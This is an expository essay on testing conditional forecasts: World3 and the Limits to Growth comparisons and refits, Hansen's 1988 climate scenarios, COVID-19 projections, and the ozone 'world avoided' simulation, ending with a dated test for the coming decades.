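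The choice of resource estimate matters even more. The world used about 340 exajoules of fossil fuel in 2000. If use grows by 2 percent a year from that level, the world will have used half of Turner's low estimate by the early 2030s and half of his high estimate by the mid-2070s. The low estimate fits the standard run better, and the high one fits the comprehensive technology scenario. Turner's low estimate leaves out most of the world's coal on the assumption that environmental concerns will keep it in the ground, a political judgment that moves the halfway date by more than forty years.

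A small choice, such as the baseline, can also determine whether a stand-in passes the test. Carbon dioxide rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to 370 in 2000. Measured from Turner's baseline of 300, the excess grew by a factor of 2.7, and the standard run was 15 percent too high. With Herrington's baseline of 297, the excess grew by a factor of 2.5, and the standard run would have failed the test because it would have been about 23 percent too high.

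In Herrington's comparison, all four scenarios had over 60 percent more pollution than the carbon dioxide data. They scored on pollution only because plastic waste fitted better and her rule required just one stand-in to pass. There is no sign that either researcher chose stand-ins to get a particular answer. Herrington's result contradicted her hypothesis, and Turner's treatment of metals worked against the book. But when stand-ins for the same variable give such different results, a point in the count is weak evidence that a scenario fits.

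Other stand-ins have a ceiling that the model's variables lack. Literacy cannot pass 100 percent, however much a country spends on schools. Calories per person cannot double, because people can eat only so much. World3 instead measures food in kilograms of grain equivalent, which can keep rising as people eat more meat. The calorie ceiling therefore exaggerates the gap between the comprehensive technology scenario and the data in Turner's comparison, where the scenario had twice as much food per person. It probably does not explain the whole gap, since meat production per person had risen by only 40 percent.

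Counting close fits also hides the direction of the errors. All four of Herrington's scenarios had less food, slightly lower welfare, a higher death rate and a larger ecological footprint than the real world. Food per person was already falling in every scenario while it was still rising in reality. The scenarios put the footprint 13 to 19 percent higher than it really was, which makes it less convincing to argue that the world has merely grown further past its limits and will collapse more severely.

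### What Turner and Herrington reply

Turner accepts that agreement with the data is "not a complete validation" of World3. He wrote in 2008 that researchers could confirm that its dynamics lead to collapse only if the collapse happened or they established that the model's thresholds and responses were accurate. Still, he knew of no other model linking the economy and the environment that had matched so many data series for so long.

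In reply to the sensitivity tests of the 1970s, he also argued that World3 should not have tracked the world for forty years if small changes in its inputs could upset its results. But those years tested only the growth phase, and the timing and form of a model's downturn can be sensitive to small changes even when its growth is not. He gave a better answer by repeating a test in which 10 percent changes to three industrial parameters had supposedly averted collapse. He found that the changes only delayed it. Industrial output per person stayed constant for decades before it fell, so the changes had worked by holding back growth, much as in the stabilized world scenario.

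Herrington says that she never meant the thresholds as strict cut-offs, only as a supplement to looking at the graphs, which are meant to show general behaviour. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she wrote that she could name no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. This praise is too generous to the version she tested. Its makers had recalibrated it to data up to 1990 and revised it again for the 2004 book, so part of the period it matched was already past. The 1972 version did forecast decades ahead, but it fitted the data less well in her thesis.

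She has a stronger argument against complacency about the technology scenario. By her account, pollution emissions should have fallen by 10 percent between 2000 and 2020 under its assumptions, and should fall by 48 percent by 2040. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen instead. Emissions are a better early indicator than the concentration of carbon dioxide, which builds up over decades and so responds slowly to changes in emissions. The rise is a reason to doubt that the world is on the technology path, but it does not show that the doubled-resources run is right about future pollution.

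### Is collapse on schedule?

The press presented these studies' findings much more confidently than the papers did, sometimes with the researchers' help. In *Limits to Growth was right. New research shows we're nearing collapse*, Turner and Alexander (2014) told *Guardian* readers to expect the early stages of collapse soon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* reported that the world was "on track for disaster". A post on the blog Energy Skeptic was titled *Limits to Growth is on schedule. Collapse likely around 2020*, although the post included an admission that things had "not gotten that bad".

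Herrington's article drew similar headlines in the summer of 2021, several months after it came out. She objected to them in the Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today* (2022). She wrote that she had not predicted the end of the world and that the scenarios had only begun to separate. She meant her findings as a call to change course while the data were still close to the stabilized world scenario.

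The studies do support a partial verdict. The warning's condition has largely held, since the world kept growing and did not adopt the policies of the stabilized-world scenario. World3 also represented that growth fairly well, which is more than its harshest critics expected. On the outcome, the studies mostly count against the original standard run, which assumed too few resources and in which decline began too early. They give little reason to think a later collapse from pollution is more or less likely.

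A collapse can be on schedule only if the world has passed some milestone that it would not have passed otherwise. One such milestone in the standard run was a steep fall in industrial output per person from about 2015, but Herrington's data show output still rising after that. The next is a halt in growth, which occurs around 2030 in her two leading scenarios. A halt at that time would be a success for World3, but it would not show whether a collapse will follow, because growth also stops in the scenario that ends in a moderate decline.

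## Verdicts from refitting the model, and what the 2020s to 2040s can show

In the standard run, industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015. When Turner repeated that date in 2014, the economist John Quiggin called it "a pretty big call", since 2015 was less than four months away. The fall did not happen, but a defender of World3 can still adjust the model's parameters to fit newer data and get new dates. Nebel and three colleagues at TH Köln did this in a paper published online in November 2023. Their refitted model still collapses, but a few years later than the original and from higher peaks.

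### How the refit worked

Nebel and colleagues took the latest version of World3, which they date to 2005, and adjusted 35 of its parameters to fit eight series of world data. A computer program repeatedly ran the model, measured how far its curves were from the data, and changed the parameters to seek a closer match. They measured the error for each series much as Turner had, dividing by the average of the data. This put people, tonnes and dollars on one scale, so the program could combine the eight errors into a single total and minimize it. The total depends on how much weight each series gets, so they also tried other weights, along with other starting values.

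The best set of parameters, which they named Recalibration23, has a total error about 18 percent below the standard run's, a modest gain given that 35 parameters could be adjusted. Either the standard run was already close to the best fit World3's equations allow, or the search missed a better one. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026), a newer calibration of World3, explains that a method that follows the slope of the error may stop at values that are better only than those nearby. Methods that sample more widely are not guaranteed to find the best values either.

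The largest relative changes were in parameters related to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution shows up in the environment, and the time cities and factories take to develop new land. Berndt Warm re-ran the refitted model in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) and gives the new capital lifetime as about 15.3 years, compared with the 14 that World3 normally uses. In the illustrative case given earlier for industrial capital, this change raises growth from 3.9 to 4.5 percent a year, which leaves about a third more capital after fifty years. More capital also uses up resources faster, so a higher peak need not come much later.

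The lifetime of capital also limits how fast industry can shrink. If all investment stopped, capital that lasts 15.3 years on average would halve in about 11 years. Warm counters that bridges, railways and houses last around 50 years, which would make the halving time 35 years. Even so, Warm suspects the decline could be steep, because repairing old structures takes a growing share of capital and energy.

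The investment writer Joachim Klement, in *the limits to growth are coming closer*, compared the new curves with the old ones. In the new curves, industrial output and food production both peak around 2025. Pollution is lower today than in the standard run but later climbs much higher, as would be expected if more of it takes longer to appear. The chemist Ugo Bardi, in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), puts the pollution peak at around 2080, at about three times today's level. According to passages quoted in Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025), Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030 and attribute it to resource depletion rather than pollution. Population starts to fall in the mid-2030s.

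Klement was most shaken by the curve for human development, which combines income, health and education. It peaks about now and falls back to near its 1900 level by 2100. But Nebel and colleagues caution that the relationships in World3 describe a growing world and may change in a shrinking one. *The Limits to Growth* made nearly the same reservation in 1972. The refit therefore gives a date for the start of decline but very little information about the eighty years after it.

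### Why the collapse survives refitting

Like the earlier million runs by Heath and colleagues, the refit is some evidence that the collapse does not depend on the particular numbers chosen in 1972. But both kept equations with a fixed stock of resources and no continuing technical progress, so almost any parameters that match the years of growth will produce a collapse later.

Data from the growth years also say little about when. Suppose, in a much simpler model, that output and resource use grow together by 2.5 percent a year until half the original resource is gone, and then fall. By 2020 people have used 40 times as much as they use in that year alone. If R is the original stock, counted in years of use at the 2020 rate, the peak comes

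ln(1 + 0.025(R/2 − 40))/0.025 years after 2020

The peak comes in 2029 with a stock of 100, in 2045 with 150 and in 2057 with 200. All three versions follow exactly the same curve up to 2020, so data to that year fit them equally well. The data would also fit a version in which the resource never runs short just as well.

Costs rise gradually in World3, so only small differences in real data will favour one resource stock over another. A brief slowdown in industry can then look like the first sign of depletion and make the projected peak earlier. Warm thinks something like this happened to Nebel and colleagues, because the slump of 2020 and the slow recovery from COVID-19 distorted the last few years of their data.

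Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues at Anglia Ruskin University in England had met the same problem eight years earlier and drawn a more cautious conclusion. Their 2015 paper, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted World3 to data for 1995 to 2012, adjusting 16 parameters to match industrial output, services, population, birth rates, life expectancy and farmland. They did the fit twice, once with resources that never ran down and no pollution, and once with both limits working as in the doubled-resources run.

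The two fits gave nearly the same economy. In both, each unit of yearly industrial output needed 3.64 units of capital, and each unit of services needed 0.58. A few of the delays in health care and family planning differed by two to five years. Eighteen years of real data were therefore hardly enough to distinguish a world with limits from one without them, so a good fit to growth does not support a forecast of later collapse.

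Pasqualino and colleagues stopped their model in 2012 and declined to assess overshoot, reasoning that nobody has accurate data on the physical limits and that a world that has not yet collapsed cannot provide them. They reported that services produced over 70 percent more per unit of capital than assumed in the doubled-resources run, while industry needed about a fifth more capital for the same output. They took the extra industrial capital as a sign that society had spent more on cleaner technology, which relies on World3's assumption that cleaner technology requires capital. They also warned that adjusting so many parameters at once might have fitted the data too closely.

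### When moving the date is honest

Warm entered the published parameters and got the same result as Nebel and colleagues, with industrial output collapsing in 2025 or earlier. No such collapse had occurred by January 2026, when Warm's article appeared. Warm then adjusted one parameter, the original stock of resources, until the model's industrial output best matched world production of motor vehicles. This raised the stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes and moved the peak to roughly the present.

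Turner in 2014 expected industry to start declining in 2015. Nebel and colleagues in 2023 expected the decline at about 2024, and Warm in 2026 expects it about now. Earlier forecasts put the peak decades ahead. Warm notes that the model's 1974 technical report put it at about 2018, and that Jørgen Randers, one of the original modelers, suggested around 2045 in a 2012 book that relied on a different projection. The recent forecasts all put the peak close to their own publication dates because data that are still rising rule out a peak in the past, and any weakness in the data suggests one soon.

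Changing a forecast's date in response to new data is honest updating if the modeler has said beforehand which data the model must match, how to measure the error, which parameters may move and when the next refit is due. The new date then follows from those rules rather than from a wish to keep the warning alive. Nebel and colleagues did well on several of these counts, since an algorithm picked the parameters and the code is public. Warm chose both the parameter and the data series after the expected slump had failed to appear, which is closer to rescuing the forecast, though Warm was open about the failure.

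Motor vehicles are also a doubtful stand-in for all of industry, because sales can stall when most families who want a car have one. The resource figure is just as doubtful. Warm checked it by plotting each year's fossil fuel production, as a share of all production so far, against the running total, and extending the line to where production would reach zero. This gives 2.05 trillion tonnes for the world as a whole, but 1.8 trillion when China and the rest of the world are estimated separately and added together. Grouping the data differently therefore changes the estimate by as much as Warm's whole correction.

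Warm offers an early check, since vehicle production between 2026 and 2028 should show which of three resource values fits best. But industry declines under all three, so the result can only help date the decline and cannot be evidence against it.

Supporters have taken the missed dates calmly. Bardi calls the original date "a little too early" and thinks some readjustment is legitimate after more than fifty years. That is partly fair, since the 1972 book firmly disclaimed exact timing. *Limits to Growth Update*, a newsletter article, treats even Warm's later, more gradual transition as "an empirical consistency check" on World3. But if the model counts as supported whether or not a peak arrives on time, the dates don't test it. Anyone who accepts a later date should also become less confident in the warning, as the earlier example of a sliding date showed.

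Refitting would be more useful if modelers held some data back. A modeler could fit World3 to data up to 2010, fit a rival with steady technical progress to the same data, and see which better predicted the data for 2011 to 2025. Both models would need a similar number of adjustable parameters, or the more flexible one would have an unfair advantage in the fitting. The years since 2023 are the first real test of this kind for Recalibration23, and the early results are not good.

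### The world in 2026

Industry was still growing in the latest data. World manufacturing expanded by 2.9 percent in 2024, according to UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency. Population grew by a little under 1 percent that year, so output per person rose by about 2 percent. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe 2026) reports that production in 118 economies rose 0.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, after a pickup at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from emerging and developing economies, and it outpaced population, which grows by about 0.2 percent a quarter. In Germany, by contrast, Warm shows that industrial production has fallen slowly since 2018, which may help explain why the end of growth looks so near to observers there.

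The evidence on food is older. Warm found no decline in world cereal or meat production up to 2023, and perhaps a slight one in fish after 2018. These figures are totals, which must grow by nearly 1 percent a year to keep food per person level. They end two years before the refitted peak, so they cannot be used to test it.

The world had 8.2 billion people in 2024. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion. Buchholz (2026), in *Global population growth is slowing*, puts the peak in 2084 and the passing of ten billion in 2061.

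| Measure | Standard run | Refitted run | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Per person, peaks in 2010 (Kimble) or about 2015 (Turner) | Peaks at about 2025 (Klement) | Still rising in early 2026 (Gweder and Silungwe) |
| Food | Per person, peaks in 2008 (Kimble) | Peaks at about 2025 (Klement) | No fall in cereals or meat up to 2023 (Warm) |
| Population | Peaks at about 2030 (Turner) or 2050 (Kimble) | Falls from the mid-2030s (Resilience) | Rising, with a peak expected in 2084 (Buchholz) |

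Klement describes the refitted curves as world totals, while the standard run's dates are for output per person. When population is growing, a total peaks later than the per-person figure, so some of the apparent delay between the two runs may come from the change of measure.

A population peak would be poor evidence for World3, whenever it came. In its 2024 report, the UN gave an 80 percent chance that population would stop growing this century, up from about 30 percent ten years earlier. Some economists expect the peak much sooner. The Chinese outlet Red Star News, in *新研究* (2026), reports a study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author in which world fertility may drop below replacement level in 2026 and population peaks in 2056 at 9 billion. That is only six years after Kimble's date for the peak in the standard run. But population falls in this forecast because people have fewer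 children, whereas in World3 it falls because hunger and failing health care kill more people, so the date of the peak alone would not distinguish the two.

### A dated test

People who want to judge the warning in the coming decades should agree on the measures now. Industrial output per person is the most useful measure, preferably as a five-year average so that one recession or pandemic does not determine the verdict. Life expectancy works better than the death rate, which rises in an ageing population even when everyone lives longer. The thresholds below are one reasonable choice.

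| By | Against the standard run | Against the refitted run | Against the behaviour mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Industrial output per person averages more in 2026–2030 than in 2021–2025 | Total industrial output and food production are both higher than in 2025 | Almost nothing yet |
| 2035 | Life expectancy is higher than in 2025 | Industrial output per person is still rising and population is growing by at least 30 million a year | Output per person is higher than in 2025, while resource use and carbon emissions are lower |
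| 2045 | Industrial output per person has had no lasting fall | Population is larger than in 2035 | The 2035 pattern has lasted another ten years and life expectancy is still rising |

The first test of the refitted run, industrial output through 2030, is also its hardest. Output will be 13 percent higher in 2030 than in 2025 if it grows by 2.5 percent a year, and 14 percent lower if it falls by 3 percent a year. Errors in the statistics are small compared with that gap. Suppose someone thinks growth through 2030 is 10 percent likely if the refitted run is right and 90 percent likely if it is wrong. Seeing that growth should cut their odds on the refitted run by a factor of nine, which would lower a 50 percent probability to 10 percent.

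The standard run is already far off, and data from 2030 will mostly confirm that. If industrial growth continues until then, the run will have put the industrial peak at least 15 years too early, the opposite of the error its makers expected. Rising life expectancy in 2035 would be a separate failure, because the run has deaths climbing from about 2020. The jump in deaths during COVID-19 is not evidence for the run, because a new virus caused it and World3 does not model epidemics.

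In the refitted run, population has been falling for about ten years by 2045. The UN and Fernández-Villaverde put the peak almost thirty years apart, but both project that population will still be growing in 2045, so that year's population data can distinguish the refitted run from both projections.

The behaviour mode is harder to test because the book's time frame for it runs to 2072. Continued growth alone would not refute it, even in 2045. The doubled-resources run reaches its industrial peak in 2028 on Kimble's reading, or in about 2035 in the version from the 1974 technical report, but in *World3 model implementations* its rapid decline begins only around 2050. Growth in 2045 would count against that run, but a defender could still say that the rapid decline was five years away.

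For this reason, the test in the last column is whether resource use and emissions fall while output rises. That pattern would show technology outpacing growth, which the critics of the 1970s expected and the runs in *The Limits to Growth* left out. It would have to continue for years, because a recession can lower emissions briefly. Even then, carbon dioxide would keep accumulating until emissions fell below the amount nature removes, so harm from pollution could still arrive late.

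Even if climate policy and recycling caused the pattern, the warning's condition would still hold, because the book's runs with those measures still ended in collapse. Only deliberate limits on the growth of population or industrial capital would mean that the condition had lapsed and that the pattern didn't count against the warning.

Critics also need a rule for the opposite case. If industrial output per person fell at least 10 percent below its peak and stayed there for five years, they should not simply blame whatever war or financial crisis was at hand. They should check whether the share of capital that goes into mining and drilling had risen sharply, as it does in both the standard run and the refitted run. If that share had stayed level, a depression or pollution would be the better explanation. Pollution would show up first in harvests and life expectancy.

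## Conditional projections that could be checked: climate, COVID-19 and ozone

Researchers in other fields have already had to judge conditional projections whose assumptions did not hold. Simply comparing those projections with the outcomes could not show whether the modelers had misjudged what people would do or their models were wrong about what would follow. Climate scientists and epidemiologists found ways to separate these two kinds of error. Ozone researchers had a harder task because a treaty stopped the growth in emissions that they had warned about.

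### Warming over time and warming per unit of forcing

Climate models calculate temperature from radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A modeler can misjudge future emissions, and therefore the forcing, but still be right about how much warming a given forcing causes.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored the two separately. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and found 14 projections in 11 papers. They then added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17. They compared each projection only with temperatures measured after its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. This is a stricter test than comparing a model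 with earlier temperatures, which modelers may have used to tune it.

The first test compared the projected and observed rates of warming. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

The second test divided the warming by the growth in forcing from human activity. Hausfather and colleagues expressed the result as the warming that would accompany a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

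implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Suppose a model assumes that forcing grows by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade and projects 0.3°C of warming per decade, while the actual figures are 0.4 watts and 0.2°C. The model's warming is 50 percent too fast, but the ratio of warming to forcing implies 1.85°C per doubling of CO2 in both cases, so the whole error comes from the assumed forcing.

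On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven that had failed the first test passed, and all five also came closer to the observed value. One projection from 1970 passed the first test but failed the second.

That reversal suggests that the correction does more than excuse bad forecasts. Several 1970s models assumed that the air warms immediately in response to forcing, ignoring the heat that the oceans slowly absorb. This made the models too sensitive. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The errors partly cancelled, so the temperature projections were more accurate than the models' physics justified. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of the best early projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous".

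Hausfather and colleagues also compared the models with a forecast of no change at all. In simplified form, their score is

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of assuming no change)

A perfect projection scores 1, and one no better than assuming no change scores 0. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Correcting for forcing made more projections consistent with observations but didn't raise the average score, because it lowered the scores of models whose errors had cancelled out.

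A forecast of no change in temperature was a fair baseline in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. A forecast that extended the cooling would have been even less accurate. By the late 1980s the world was clearly warming, so a forecast that extended the warming would have been a stricter baseline, but the study did not include one. The 17 projections are also not all independent of each other, since five of them come from two papers by the same group.

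### Hansen's three scenarios

Three of those five come from James Hansen of NASA, who told the US Senate in June 1988 that greenhouse warming had begun. In *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) had run one climate model under three assumptions about greenhouse gases. The growth of these gases kept accelerating in Scenario A, slowed to a constant rate in Scenario B, and stopped after 2000 in Scenario C. The 1988 paper called B "perhaps the most plausible of the three", but Hansen also described A as "business as usual". That label caused as much trouble here as it did for World3.

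The first prominent verdict on Hansen's 1988 projection came in 1998, when Pat Michaels, a critic of climate forecasts, told Congress that it was "an astounding failure". He compared a projected rise of 0.45°C between 1988 and 1997 with an observed 0.11°C, in a passage reproduced by Skeptical Science, a website that answers such critics. The projected figure came from Scenario A, and according to RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018), Michaels had erased the other two scenarios from the graph. Skeptical Science points out that the actual forcing by 1998 was closest to Scenario C. Michaels had therefore tested a projection whose condition had not been met, over a period so short that natural swings in temperature could hide much of the trend.

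Thirty years of data allow a better test. Scenario B had about 54 percent more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017, and its forcing grew about 27 percent too fast. Since warming is roughly forcing times the response to it, the remaining error is

1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21 percent too much for each unit of forcing. Slightly more than half of the overall error came from the assumed gases and the rest from the model. The table gives rough figures for all three scenarios, some derived from the skill scores.

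| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Warming | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% too fast | About 60% too much | About 20% too little |
| B | 27% too fast | 54% too much | About 20% too much |
| C | Almost none after 2000 | About 35% too little | About 70% too much |

The last column has three different results for the same model because the correction works only when forcing changes gradually. Oceans take decades to warm, so in Scenario A the temperature lagged behind the rapidly rising forcing, and in Scenario C the oceans kept warming after the forcing had levelled off. Hausfather and colleagues found A and B consistent with observations after the correction, but not C, which they treat as a case where the method does not work.

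According to RealClimate, the emissions error in Scenarios A and B came from too much methane, nitrous oxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), while carbon dioxide was close to reality. Hansen's group had designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments agreed to limit CFCs, industrial gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The excess CFCs alone nearly account for Scenario B's excess forcing.

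RealClimate then cuts Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C per decade by 20 to 30 percent and gets 0.20 to 0.22°C, almost exactly the observed 0.19 to 0.21°C. This is slightly too generous to the model, because correcting an overshoot of 20 to 30 percent means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23°C. The model was somewhat too sensitive. RealClimate accepts this in the same post, where it suggests that a sensitivity of 3.6°C per doubling of CO2 would have fitted better than the model's 4.2°C.

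McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, object to the whole correction. They argue that converting gas concentrations into forcing is part of what a climate model does, so nobody should adjust the forcing afterwards. They are right in principle, because if Hansen had assumed the right amounts of gas and calculated too much forcing from them, the error would be in the model. But they agree that Scenario B had too much methane and CFCs, and Hansen assumed those amounts rather than calculating them with the model.

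They also point out that Scenario C matched the observed trend best from 1982 to 2017, projecting 0.18°C of warming per decade against an observed 0.17 to 0.19°C. Scenario C assumed that carbon dioxide would stop rising at 368 parts per million in 2000, but the real concentration reached 407 by 2017. They therefore suggest that greenhouse gases may have had very little effect after the 1990s. A simpler explanation is that Scenario C combined too little forcing with too strong a response. Their argument shows the risk of picking the scenario with the best-fitting outcome without checking whether its condition held. Turner and Herrington ran the same risk when they ranked World3's scenarios mainly by fit.

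### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

Epidemics run their course in months, so epidemiologists can quickly learn whether their assumptions held. On 16 March 2020, *Report 9* by Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The results informed British policy.

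The figure follows from a few inputs. Each infected person was assumed to infect 2.4 others while nobody was immune, a number called R0. In the simplest epidemic model, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

With an R0 of 2.4, z is 88 percent. *Report 9* got 81 percent from a more detailed simulation, in which people met others at home, at school, at work and in the community. About 0.9 percent of infected people would die. Multiplying 65 million people by 0.81 and 0.009 gives about 470,000 deaths, close to the simulation's result.

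Raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases projected deaths from 410,000 to 550,000. The fatality rate matters more. Ferguson and colleagues gave it a range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent, and scaling deaths in proportion to that rate gives about 230,000 to 790,000.

Britain went into lockdown a week after the report came out, and many people had already begun to stay at home. Somewhat more than 150,000 people in Britain died of COVID-19 in the first two years. That toll neither confirms nor refutes the projection of 510,000 deaths, because the projection assumed no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, and that condition was not met (as in the last row of the earlier table).

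Even without a lockdown, 510,000 deaths would have been a poor forecast. Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour without government orders, so the figure describes an extreme case. Subtracting the real toll from it does not show how many lives the lockdown saved, because that depends on how far people would have protected themselves anyway, which *Report 9* did not project. The figure was also too low in one respect, since it left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused.

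A later Imperial study estimated that control measures had saved about 3.1 million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, according to Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. This is weak support for *Report 9*, because the study comes from the same institution and also depends on a modelled epidemic that nobody observed. Separate measurements of the fatality rate, or evidence from places where the virus spread with few controls, would be better support.

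*Report 9* also contained projections whose conditions came closer to being met. It projected around 250,000 deaths if Britain only slowed the epidemic, by isolating cases, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly. With stricter measures that switched on and off as intensive care units filled and emptied, the total over two years ranged from 5,600 to 120,000. The real toll was above that range, but part of the gap again comes from the assumptions, because Britain did not follow those rules for switching measures and faced more contagious variants that the simulation did not include.

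On 25 March 2020, two days into the lockdown, Ferguson made a claim that was easier to judge. He told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000, given the restrictions and extra hospital capacity, according to a magazine report quoted by the fact-checking website Truth or Fiction (2020). The earlier figure of 510,000 rested on different conditions, so the new one did not retract it. The restrictions stayed in force and the toll still passed 20,000 about a month later, which counts against the lower figure, even though it had sounded more moderate.

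### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made conditional projections on a much larger scale. Between February 2021 and November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospitalizations and deaths, covering the next 12 to 52 weeks. Most rounds combined two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less contagious variant, to make four scenarios. Between four and nine teams ran their own models on each scenario, and the Hub merged the results into one projection, called an ensemble.

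Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first evaluated the scenarios' assumptions. For example, they compared assumed vaccine uptake with the government's vaccination records. In 14 of the 19 cases they could check, the real value fell between the high and low assumptions for at least most of the period. They could not check assumptions about masks and distancing because no data matched them closely enough.

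They then selected the weeks in which a scenario was close to reality. When an unanticipated variant came to cause more than half of US infections, they dropped the rest of that round. This happened in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks in. For the remaining weeks, they kept the one or two scenarios with the most accurate assumptions. This left about 31 percent of all the combinations of scenario and week, which they used to judge the models.

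One measure was coverage, the share of real values that fell inside a model's ranges. If 95 percent ranges are well calibrated, about 95 percent of real values should fall inside them. The other measure was an error score that adds the width of each range to a penalty for missing the real value. For a 95 percent range, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the real value falls outside, so forecasters gain nothing by making their ranges too wide or too narrow.

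| Measure | Cases | Hospitalizations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real values inside the ensemble's 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Real values inside a typical single model's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's error against assuming no change | 46% lower | 39% lower | 58% lower |
| Ensemble's error against four-week forecasts | 48% higher | 41% higher | 104% higher |

Single models were badly overconfident, and combining them into an ensemble removed much, but not all, of that overconfidence. The ensemble performed clearly better than assuming that numbers would stay at their current level. It performed worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, but those could use much more recent data. The ensemble had an advantage too, because Howerton and colleagues chose the best scenarios afterwards, while the short-term forecasters had only one attempt each.

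The ensemble was weakest at anticipating change. It got the direction of the trend right 43 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for assuming that the current trend would continue. When numbers were rising, which is when a health department would most want a warning, it projected a rise only 24 percent of the time.

Sorting by condition also showed which failures were due to the models. Two rounds in the summer of 2021 assumed roughly the right contagiousness for the Delta variant, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave. Likely reasons include vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people relaxing during a lull. These rounds count against the models because the main stated conditions held. In the first Omicron wave, the assumptions were again about right, and the models did well.

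If the models had been accurate, the scenarios with the most realistic assumptions should also have had the most accurate results. They did in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a projection could look accurate because a wrong assumption offset an error in the model, as with Hansen's Scenario C. Howerton and colleagues suggest the cleaner method of rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred. Any remaining error would then come from the model or from unmeasured conditions.

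### The ozone loss that a treaty prevented

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments ended most production of the gases. The massive ozone losses scientists had feared did not happen.

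Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, which they called the "world avoided". They assumed that nobody had raised the alarm and that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3 percent a year from 1974. In the simulation, 17 percent of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, when the midday summer sun at middle latitudes burns skin in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

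Much of the loss comes late and suddenly. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays steady until about 2053, then almost disappears within five years. Rising air cools this layer until ice clouds form, and reactions on the clouds destroy ozone faster. With less ozone, the layer absorbs less sunlight, cools further and forms more clouds. An observer in that world in 2045 could have pointed to decades of steady tropical ozone as evidence against a collapse, much as people now point to steady economic growth.

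A simulation like this needs support from outside the model, because nobody will ever observe the world it describes. For the ozone simulation, laboratory measurements had independently established the chemistry. The destructive reactions on cloud surfaces already cause the ozone hole over Antarctica every spring, so the tropical collapse extends a known process to a new place. When Newman and colleagues ran the same model with the real history of emissions, it reproduced past ozone and chlorine well, though with slightly too much ozone overall. A second model with a quite different design agreed closely with the first, including on the tropical collapse.

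According to NASA Earth Observatory, measurements since the treaty show that the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals has followed the path calculated for a world with the latest restrictions, and that ozone at middle latitudes has rebounded somewhat. These measurements confirm that the treaty changed the condition and that ozone responds when chlorine falls, but not what would happen at chlorine levels far above any the atmosphere has reached. The projected loss of 17 percent by 2020 is therefore better supported than the projected loss of 67 percent by 2065.

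Estimates of the size of the loss vary. A 1996 study assumed that the gases would grow by 5 to 7 percent a year and found that 10 percent of the ozone would be gone by 1999, when chlorine was approaching the level that the 2009 simulation reached in about 2019. Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the 2009 simulation, told Live Science's *Earth's Future* that "the quantities may not be absolutely correct" but that the basic results were clear.

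The assumed growth of 3 percent has to be justified separately, since no atmospheric model can show how much CFC people would have bought. It looks cautious compared with the growth of 12 to 17 percent a year before 1974, though young industries seldom grow that fast for long. Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can know the figure, and note that their simulation covers a wide range of chlorine levels. A reader who expects slower growth can look up the ozone loss at a lower chlorine level and assume that it would happen later. Like the climate test, this separates how ozone responds to chlorine from the guess about how much chlorine there would have been.

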